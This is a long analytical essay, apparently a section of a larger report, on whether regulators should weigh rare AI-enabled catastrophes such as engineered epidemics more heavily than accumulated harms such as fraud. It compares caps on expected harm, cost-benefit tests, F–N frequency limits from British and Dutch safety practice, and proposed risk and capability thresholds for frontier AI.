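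The first premise is that uncertainty about a risk makes its tail heavier. Suppose losses follow a bell curve, but researchers have only ten observations to estimate its spread from. If they knew the spread exactly, the chance of a loss more than six standard deviations above the average would be about 1 in a billion. Since they may have underestimated the spread, they should put the chance at roughly 1 in 10,000. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data gives a power-law tail.

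The second premise is that money matters more to people who have less. Under one common assumption, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

We can measure a catastrophe by the number of times it halves the world's consumption. Each extra halving makes a dollar four times as valuable, but under the power law above, 101 halvings are only about 10% less likely than 100. Each further halving therefore adds more to the expected value of an extra future dollar than the one before, which makes that expected value infinite. This result, called the "dismal theorem", implies that society should be willing to give up almost everything today to make sure that people have something later.

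William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the debate, including his reply, has centred on the limitations of the welfare formula that Weitzman used. In that formula, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the formula implies that society should spend nearly all its income to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything, which is hard to accept. If extinction is instead an enormous but finite loss, its expected harm is also finite, and the answer depends on the size of that loss, just as the average death toll of an epidemic depends on the cap.

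Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The objection doesn't refute the weaker claim that very unlikely outcomes can make up most of the expected harm. That claim doesn't require infinite spending, which would be useless as a guide anyway if several catastrophes each required it.

The same welfare formula would give most catastrophes little extra weight. If everyone loses the same share x of their consumption, the loss counts for 1/(1 − x) times its dollar value. Programme B's $10 trillion is about 9% of the world's yearly output, so it would count for 1.1 times its dollar value. A 90% loss would count for ten times its dollar value, and a 99% loss for a hundred times. The theorem therefore matters for an epidemic that might destroy most of civilisation, but hardly at all for a worm that does $100 billion of damage.

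### Counting every death the same

The simplest argument for equal weight is that a death is equally bad for the person who dies whether one other person dies or a million do. If nothing else about the deaths matters, only the expected number should count. Standard cost-benefit analysis works this way, multiplying expected deaths by a value per life. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used, each of the two threats has an expected cost of about $22 billion a year.

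Giving catastrophes extra weight can also lead a government to choose something that makes everyone less safe. Suppose it must expose a million people to one of two risks. Under the first, each person has an independent 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 people die. Under the second, there is a 0.09% chance that all of them die together, which is 900 deaths on average, and each person is safer. But with γ = 1.2, the first counts as about 4,000 deaths and the second as about 14,000, so the government chooses the first.

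A defender of extra weight can reply that people care about more than their own survival. They may want their town or country to continue after they die, and the second risk could end it. But other concerns favour sharing the same fate. Rheinberger and Treich contrast the US President and Vice President, who travel separately so that one accident can't kill both, with a family choosing among four planes, one of which is defective. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the family should fly together. Each person's risk is the same either way, but flying together almost removes the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

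Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with a preference for sharing risks fairly, as Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk*. The example below shows why with two people. Their chances of dying add up to 20% in each row, so the expected number of deaths is always 0.2.

| How the risk is shared | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 20% risk, the other none | 80% | 20% | 0% |
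| Each has an independent 10% risk | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| A coin toss decides who has the 20% risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| One accident with a 10% chance would kill both | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The second row is fairer than the first, but it adds a 1% chance that both people die. If L₁ is the badness of one death and L₂ the badness of two, someone who prefers the second row must believe that

0.18 × L₁ + 0.01 × L₂ < 0.20 × L₁, so L₂ < 2 × L₁

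Anyone who prefers the fair arrangement must believe that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. A catastrophe-averse person believes they are more than twice as bad, and so has to prefer the unfair arrangement.

The proof assumes that the two people's risks are independent. In the third row, the coin gives each person a 10% chance of dying but no chance that both die, so fairness and catastrophe aversion no longer conflict. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* notes that Keeney's assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, and works out when the conflict persists for linked risks. An epidemic is much more like the last row, where one cause kills both people or neither.

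*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes a fair process from a fair distribution of the eventual deaths. The coin toss is a fair process, but if it leads to a death, one person dies and the other lives. In the last row, either both people live or both die, so someone who cares most about equal outcomes would choose that option, although it is the most catastrophic.

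In *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, Bommier and Zuber (2008) apply the same ideas to the end of the world. They call this preference catastrophe avoidance, and describe the objection that it implies sacrificing the last generation for certain is better than taking a 50% chance of losing the last two. The average loss is one generation either way, but the second option could lose both.

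They also prove that a planner who wants to avoid catastrophes will give less weight to the future. If p is the chance that the world ends in any period and a measures the strength of the planner's catastrophe avoidance, then in the case they study

discount rate = p + (1 − p) × a

With p = 0.1% and a = 2%, the rate is about 2.1% per period, so the averse planner counts welfare 50 periods from now at 35% of its present value, while a neutral planner counts it at 95%. The averse planner worries most about a world in which few people ever live and they make sacrifices for descendants who never exist. This result should trouble anyone who wants to give catastrophes extra weight because they threaten future generations.

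### What people say they prefer

Surveys mostly find that people don't want catastrophes to be given extra weight. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list for choices involving lives, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In a 1995 study of the London Underground, 20% of 222 people agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. One of Rheinberger's experiments, on road accidents, implies a γ of 0.84, which would make the rare disaster in the earlier example about a third as bad as the yearly deaths.

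But the answers depend on the wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. 72% chose the certain option when the options were described in terms of people saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same options were described in terms of deaths.

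Some of the studies measure fairness more than attitudes to catastrophe. In one by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half of the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. That is technically the more catastrophic option, but the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal doses, which is too small a difference to be a reasonable basis for the choice.

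Most of the studies also involve fewer than 1,000 lives, so they provide little evidence about an epidemic that kills millions. People become less sensitive to each additional death as the numbers grow, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. A person may therefore accept a catastrophe because they can't imagine it, rather than because they judge it no worse than the same harm spread out. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it is unclear whether people are or should be catastrophe averse.

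### Reasons to give accumulated harm more weight

Programme A is almost certain to have about a million victims every year, so a policy that reduces it is almost certain to help someone. A policy against Programme B will probably seem to have achieved nothing for 30 years. Spending to reduce Programme A is therefore easier to defend, but the certainty of its harm doesn't make that harm greater. The people a pathogen might kill are just as real, even if the chance is small.

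A better argument is based on who bears the loss. Under the welfare formula used for the dismal theorem, a fraud that takes half of what its victim has to live on counts for twice its dollar value, while Programme B's loss counts for only 1.1 times its dollar value if everyone shares it equally. Adding up losses in dollars can therefore understate the harm from small crimes more than the harm from a catastrophe. The reverse could be true if the catastrophe fell mainly on one poor country, or if the frauds mostly hit rich firms.

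Estimates of frequent harm are also easier to check. Surveys can correct some errors in estimates of fraud, but not in estimates of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. These errors matter when comparing threats, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high, even if each estimate was equally likely to be too low. Suppose that ten threats each really cost $10 billion a year, and that each estimate could be up to ten times too high or too low, distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale. The highest estimate will typically be around $70 billion, so a regulator who concentrates on that threat would probably have chosen it because of an error. The lowest estimate will typically be far too low, so ignoring the threats that seem smallest would also be a mistake.

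Public fear can also distort priorities. Paul Slovic and other psychologists have found that dread strongly affects how people judge risks. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread explains why one study found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents, which individuals can hardly control, while another found the opposite for road accidents. An engineered virus seems much more like a nuclear accident, and invoice fraud more like a road accident. If voters and politicians already focus too much on dreaded risks, giving those risks extra weight in official calculations would make the imbalance worse.

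Dread doesn't always attract attention to catastrophes, however. Sunstein has argued that rich countries spend too much on unlikely disasters because the public fears them, but has also worried that governments would give the one-in-a-million problem the lowest priority. Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, explains that both can happen because people may exaggerate the risk of rare events they have seen, such as plane crashes, and ignore those that have never happened. An engineered epidemic is dreadful to imagine but has no precedent, so it isn't obvious whether the public worries about one too much or too little.

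People may also blame those responsible for repeated small harms more than those responsible for a rare large one. In one of the road-safety studies, participants thought that planners should answer for repeated small accidents but tended to attribute rare large ones to chance. An AI company can expect its service to help some criminals every day, so it can't easily attribute the resulting frauds to chance. That affects how much blame the company deserves but not how much the victims suffer.

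### Can small harms build into a crisis?

Accumulated harm might also cause a catastrophe, although the arguments above treat the two as alternatives. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI system abruptly causes a disaster, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

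Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Criminals break into household devices and steal identities on a large scale, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Meanwhile, manipulation and surveillance have destroyed trust, and automation has put many people out of work. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't respond together. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

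One objection is that many societies have collapsed without causing human extinction. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid did. But Covid also shows that the world can recover from a global shock. The reply makes a wider collapse more plausible without showing that it would be permanent.

Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many disruptions would interact. Kasirzadeh proposes watching for early warnings and simulating the connections between disruptions, but acknowledges that researchers still have to develop and test such models. Researchers can therefore use the scenario to help decide what to measure, but not yet to estimate expected harm.

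Bales divides a similar account into three claims: AI causes several kinds of harm, these harms make one another much worse, and together they cause a catastrophe. The name "polycrisis" refers to the interaction between the harms. Cyberattacks could use up the money and attention that governments need for other problems, or help weapons spread by exposing the knowledge needed to make them. Unemployment could cause unrest, and disinformation could make it harder to agree on a response. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out cases where AI helps defence more than attack.

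Cybercrime clearly satisfies the first claim. The $500 billion baseline is large, although only about half a per cent of the world economy. Some evidence supports the second claim, since criminals use data stolen in one attack to commit frauds later. But Bales's example of a costly attack is WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, less than a thousandth of what the service spends in a year. WannaCry shows that an attack can disrupt hospitals, but it doesn't show that repeated attacks would exhaust them.

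A yearly total doesn't show whether harm is building up in Kasirzadeh's sense. Programme A costs $100 billion over ten years if each year's frauds leave society no weaker. If each year's harm made the next year's 5% larger, the total would be $126 billion. At 30%, the total would be $426 billion, and the harm in the tenth year would be more than ten times that in the first. Researchers who want to test the accumulative account therefore need to estimate this feedback as well as the losses.

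Some of the feedback in cybercrime reduces later harm, because victims, banks and software firms improve their defences after attacks. Even if those defences fall behind, cybercrime alone seems unlikely to destroy civilisation. It fits the accumulative account much better as one of several pressures on hospitals, banks and governments.

Even Kasirzadeh's scenario needs a large event to set off the collapse. That event, blackouts on three continents, would presumably be harder to cause than the American blackout that van der Merwe studied. The earlier harms matter because they make the attack more likely or leave society less able to recover from it.

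Programmes A and B would then no longer be separate. If years of fraud and intrusion raised the yearly chance of Programme B's $10 trillion event from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, expected harm would rise by $5 billion a year, on top of the $10 billion that the frauds cost directly. An aggregate model would leave out the $5 billion because it comes from a rare event, as would a single-event model that kept the chance of that event fixed. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales estimates how large such an effect might be.

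## Rules for deciding when a risk is unacceptable

To decide whether to accept a risk, a regulator needs both an estimate of it and a decision rule, such as a cap on expected harm, a comparison of costs with benefits, or a limit on how often events of a given size may happen. Regulators have long used such rules for chemical plants, flood defences and nuclear reactors.

### A cap on expected harm

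Programmes A and B each cost $10 billion a year on average, so a cap of $5 billion would forbid both and a cap of $20 billion would allow both. No cap on this average can separate them because, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains, an expected value doesn't show whether a risk comes from many small scenarios or a few large ones.

Some regulators cap the risk to each person instead of the total. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy document from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests that no activity should normally expose a member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year. It treats a yearly chance of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

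A cap on each person's annual risk of death protects people who live beside a hazard, but it works badly for a hazard that poses a small risk to everyone. In Righetti's central AI scenario, epidemics kill an expected 14,000 people a year, which is a risk of less than 2 in a million for each of the world's 8 billion people. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 800,000 deaths a year.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, from the same Dutch engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, such faults would kill about one person a century. If it sells 10 million, they would kill about 100 people a year, although each car is as safe as before. An AI model with a very large number of users could likewise do a lot of harm in total while adding little risk per user.

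### Weighing costs against benefits

A cost-benefit test compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and halves the harm from either programme prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so it passes the test in both cases. Like the cap, this test distinguishes between the programmes only if the analyst gives catastrophes extra weight.

British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major accident hazards, suggests that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit should start at 1 and rise with the risk, perhaps to 10. A fraud filter that costs $3 billion a year and prevents $2 billion of losses would fail an ordinary cost-benefit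 test, but a regulator who used a ratio of 2 would require it.

HSE applies this test to a middle range of risks. It seldom asks for more safeguards when a risk is below that range. If the risk is above the range, the activity must normally stop or become safer, whatever its benefits. HSE argues that cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk, but society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are.

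Cost-benefit analysis can give a clear answer even when the estimates are poor. Righetti valued the extra deaths in the central AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, and the forecasters in the 2025 study thought safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. On these figures, safeguards costing $1 billion a year would be worth having even if Righetti's estimate were 50 times too high.

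Deciding whether to allow an AI model at all is harder, because it requires an estimate of the model's benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since it may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

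### Limits on how often large events happen

An F–N curve shows how often, per year, events killing N or more people are expected. Suppose that a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident:

- a fire that kills 2 people, with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year
- an explosion that kills 20, with a frequency of 1 in 10,000
- a gas release that kills 200, with a frequency of 1 in a million

All three accidents kill at least two people, so F(2) is the sum of their frequencies, 0.001101. Only the explosion and the gas release kill 20 or more, so F(20) is 0.000101. Only the gas release kills 200, so F(200) is 0.000001. Engineers plot these values on logarithmic axes as a staircase that descends to the right. A regulator can draw a limit line and require the whole staircase to stay below it.

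HSE proposes one point on such a line. For a single major industrial site, it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

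A limit at a single point does not count smaller events. A threat that killed 2,500 people every year in separate incidents would pass, but a 1-in-1,000 chance of 2.5 million deaths at once would fail.

To draw a full line, HSE assumed a slope of −1 on the logarithmic plot, so accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is F = 0.01/N. The Dutch line for industrial sites, which TU Delft gives as F = 0.001/N², has a slope of −2, so accidents ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. Koessler and colleagues quote a Dutch nuclear limit of 10⁻⁵/N² for 10 × N deaths, which is the same line with deaths counted in tens.

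| Deaths in one event | British line (0.01/N) | Dutch line (0.001/N²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 billion |

The chemical plant passes the British test at every point but fails the Dutch test, which is 500 times as strict for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

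The Dutch limit was a guide value with no hard legal force, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV. A report by the Dutch ministry VROM records advisers' complaints that officials found the measure awkward to use and many people found it hard to understand, partly because it is a curve and not a single number. The current Environment Act no longer prescribes the curve, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, but authorities must still consider the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

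### What the slope does

The area under an F–N curve gives the expected number of deaths. An accident that kills 20 people counts towards F(1), F(2) and every value up to F(20), so it adds its frequency to the sum 20 times. If f(n) is the frequency of accidents that kill exactly n people, then

F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … = 1 × f(1) + 2 × f(2) + 3 × f(3) + … = expected deaths per year

For the chemical plant, both sides come to 0.0042 deaths a year.

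Suppose a risk lies exactly on a line with a slope of −1, so that F(N) = C/N. The frequency of accidents that kill exactly n people is C/n − C/(n + 1), and multiplying this by n gives C/(n + 1) deaths a year. Over a tenfold band of sizes, such as 100 to 999 deaths, the total is about C × ln 10, or 2.3C, wherever the band starts.

With a slope of −2, accidents that kill about n people contribute roughly 2C/n² deaths a year. Each tenfold band then contributes about a tenth as much as the one before:

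| Deaths in one event | Expected deaths per year on the British line | Expected deaths per year on the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.019 | 0.00145 |
| 10–99 | 0.023 | 0.00018 |
| 100–999 | 0.023 | 0.00002 |

On the Dutch line, accidents with fewer than ten deaths account for 88% of the expected deaths because the line permits so few large accidents. A steeper slope therefore means more catastrophe aversion.

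A slope of −1 corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 1, which has an infinite mean unless something limits the size of events. The British line therefore gives a finite total of expected deaths only if it ends at some maximum number of deaths. HSE puts the limit on expected deaths at 75,000. If the unit is deaths per million years, this matches a line that ends at 1,000 deaths, because 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 deaths a year.

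A slope of −2 can come from limiting the standard deviation. A Dutch committee on flood defences, whose method TU Delft describes, proposed a national limit on

expected deaths + 3 × standard deviation

For an event that kills n people with a small probability p, the standard deviation of the death toll is about n × √p. To keep it below a fixed limit, p must stay below a constant divided by n². (The textbook gives 0.1 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths, but the correct figure is 1.0.) In dollars, the committee's formula gives about $10 billion for Programme A and $958 billion for Programme B, so it distinguishes two risks that a cap on expected harm would treat alike.

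Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) came to prefer expected deaths as its measure because research had questioned formulas that give large accidents extra weight. But under guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, officials should still consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a safeguard costs too much. Catastrophe aversion can therefore affect the decision through an official's judgement even when it isn't in the formula.

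### Evans and Verlander's objection

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that limit lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The outcome depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or goes furthest above it.

For example, suppose that the only possible accident at one plant kills 50 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 5,000 per year. The plant fails the British test, although it causes only 0.011 expected deaths a year. A second plant whose curve stays just below the line up to 1,000 deaths passes, although it causes almost seven times as many expected deaths.

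*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example of inconsistency. One system kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 per year, and another kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01. If the limit on the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people is 1/N, both systems are just tolerable. Together, they should be just tolerable under a limit twice as high, 2/N. But the combined frequency of accidents that kill 10 or more is 0.11, only 55% of the new limit of 0.2.

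The same arithmetic can make two intolerable systems look acceptable. If both frequencies were 50% higher, each system would be intolerable on its own, but together they would reach only 83% of the doubled limit. A company could exploit this by choosing whether to present its risks as one activity or several.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, the average badness of the outcomes. This avoids the inconsistency because the totals for separate systems add up. A catastrophe-averse regulator could still give larger events extra weight when calculating the average.

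The objection is strongest when a line alone determines whether a risk is accepted. Under the Dutch policy that TU Delft describes, authorities had to explain why they accepted a risk, whether it was above or below the line. Used this way, the line leads authorities to look more closely at large accidents, but they still have to make the decision themselves.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Regulators can't simply apply a risk limit from the chemical industry to AI misuse. Righetti put the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths at 0.15% without AI, which is already 1,500 times the British limit. But that limit applies to a single industrial site, whereas Righetti's estimate covers attackers worldwide.

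Existing limits also differ. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

One proposal is for companies to first decide how much risk is too much, then use threat models to identify the capabilities that would push risk past that limit, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Setting a risk threshold commits a company to a limit before it knows the results for a particular model. It also gives biology and cyber a common unit of risk, so that a company doesn't accidentally accept far more risk in one than in the other.

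Righetti's model can illustrate the method. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If AI helps only science and engineering graduates, each percentage point increase in the share of graduates who can make the virus adds about 0.03 points to that chance. The capability threshold is therefore an increase of about 3 percentage points in that share. If ten times as many people are willing to attack as Righetti assumes, the threshold falls to 0.3 points.

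Even the trial with 153 novices was far too small to detect either gain reliably. Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

The form of a threshold should also depend on the kind of harm it covers. One example limits how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. This suits a rare event such as a worm, but not everyday fraud, because criminals are already certain to steal billions of dollars every year and that likelihood can't rise. A threshold for fraud has to limit the increase in total losses.

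A regulator must also decide how many threats each limit covers. American space regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single combined limit of 100 in a million. Separate limits for pathogens, computer worms and attacks on power grids would likewise add up to a total that someone ought to choose deliberately.

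In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, find that many companies' cyber risk thresholds rely on capability tests or narrow scenarios alone. They want thresholds with numbers, even uncertain ones, so that people can tell when a model is approaching them. The paper builds on the group's 2025 work on intolerable risks, which called for thresholds that consider a range of threat scenarios and their effects.

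Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. They demonstrate it on phishing and don't propose a final threshold. Analysts can update the whole network when they get new evidence about one part, and phishing is a favourable test case because it happens constantly and keeps producing new evidence. They would have far less new evidence for updating a network for engineered epidemics.

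### Who can check the estimate?

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, and faults of that kind led to the Three Mile Island accident the same year. The commission later set a benchmark for the probability of core damage of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

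A country with 100 reactors exactly at that limit would expect one such accident a century, so its regulators can't check the estimate just by waiting. But they can check parts of it against records of common failures, such as faulty pumps and valves. Core damage also comes before any release of radiation, so the limit doesn't depend on an estimate of deaths.

Aviation has much more experience to draw on. Murray and colleagues point out that the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. With 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times, a fleet would accumulate that many hours in just over 11 years.

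AI misuse has no comparable record. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk, but a loose one. Thirty years without an epidemic would rule out only a yearly chance above about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, more than 60 times Righetti's estimate. That limit also applies only if the risk stays the same, which it wouldn't if AI gave more people the means to attack.

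A company that estimates the risk from its own models has a reason to make the estimate low, and it may be impossible to prove the estimate wrong before a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each estimate a different step, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the final estimate. Regulators could also produce their own estimates. Each has only part of the information, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit on risk, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

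Assessors could build a track record by predicting results that can be checked, such as the outcome of the trial with novices. A good record is a reason to trust an assessor more on the parts of a catastrophe estimate, but it can't confirm the whole estimate.

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that an auditor could check directly. A company would have to add safeguards once its model's success rate on the simulated network attack was distinguishable from zero, with the number of trials and the computing budget fixed in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky result, they require the lower end of the success rate's Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero.

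That requirement doesn't have the intended effect, because the lower end of this interval is above zero after even one success. Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 40% chance of crossing it in 10 trials and a 99% chance in 100. An auditor could still enforce the rule if everyone used the same number of trials, but no organisation currently has the power to do so. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard.

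### Using a cap and a frequency limit together

A cap on expected harm and a limit on large events can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a regulator considers two rules for the harm that AI adds. The first caps expected harm at $20 billion a year, and the second limits events that cost $1 trillion or more to a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. The second rule is one point on an F–N curve measured in dollars, and TU Delft's *Risk Curve* says that such curves can use any measurable quantity.

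| Risk | Expected harm per year | Yearly chance of a $1 trillion event | Cap on expected harm | Frequency limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | $10 billion | Almost zero | Passes | Passes |
| Programme A with seven times as many frauds | $70 billion | Almost zero | Fails | Passes |
| Programme B | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | Passes | Fails |
| Programme B made 20 times less likely | $0.5 billion | 1 in 20,000 | Passes | Passes |

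The larger fraud programme costs about as much as Anterola and colleagues estimate a Mythos-level public service would add in costs. The frequency limit alone would allow that programme, and Programme B would be allowed if the cap were the only rule. Lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem, because bringing Programme B down to 1 in 10,000 would take a cap of $1 billion, which would also require Programme A to shrink by nine-tenths.

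The regulator could require every risk to pass both rules. The Dutch flood committee's method is a precedent. According to TU Delft's textbook, the method is to calculate the highest acceptable chance of a flood in three ways, from the risk to each person, the risk of many deaths at once, and the economic costs, and then use the strictest result. In the textbook's example, the limit on individual risk is strictest where a flood would kill only a few people, and the limit on mass deaths is strictest where it could kill many.

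Using both rules can misdirect spending. This pair would allow $20 billion a year of expected harm from fraud but only $1 billion from Programme B, so it counts each dollar of expected harm from the catastrophe as 20 times as bad as a dollar from fraud. That is hard to justify unless the world could never recover from the catastrophe. If the extra weight is too high, the regulator will spend money on preventing catastrophes when the same money would have prevented more harm elsewhere.

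The rules also leave a gap. A 1-in-50 yearly chance of a $900 billion event has an expected cost of $18 billion a year, so it passes both. The regulator could close the gap by adding limits for smaller events, but enough of these would make a full F–N line, and Evans and Verlander's objection would apply again.

Regulators would need to divide the frequency limit among AI models as well. Ten models that each add an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe would together add about 1 in 1,000, the same as Programme B. The Dutch committee divided a national limit among sites, and its formula gives the Dutch industrial line if there are 1,000 sites. AI regulators would find this harder because the risks from separate models don't simply add up, and neither does the fraud they add.

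The greatest difficulty is that applying the frequency limit depends on the estimate that is hardest to check. If a company estimated the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 30,000 and the estimate was ten times too low, the true chance would be 1 in 3,000, more than three times the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety for harm that is more severe and harder to reverse, and the regulator could add one by comparing the limit with the top of the company's range instead of the middle. But this would block some models that are safe enough and reward companies for reporting ranges that are too narrow.

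The two rules therefore need different kinds of enforcement. For fraud, a regulator could set a provisional cap and revise it as evidence about AI's part in the losses improves. For catastrophes, it would be safer to use the frequency limit to choose capability thresholds and safeguards in advance than to accept a company's estimate just below the limit as proof that a model is safe.
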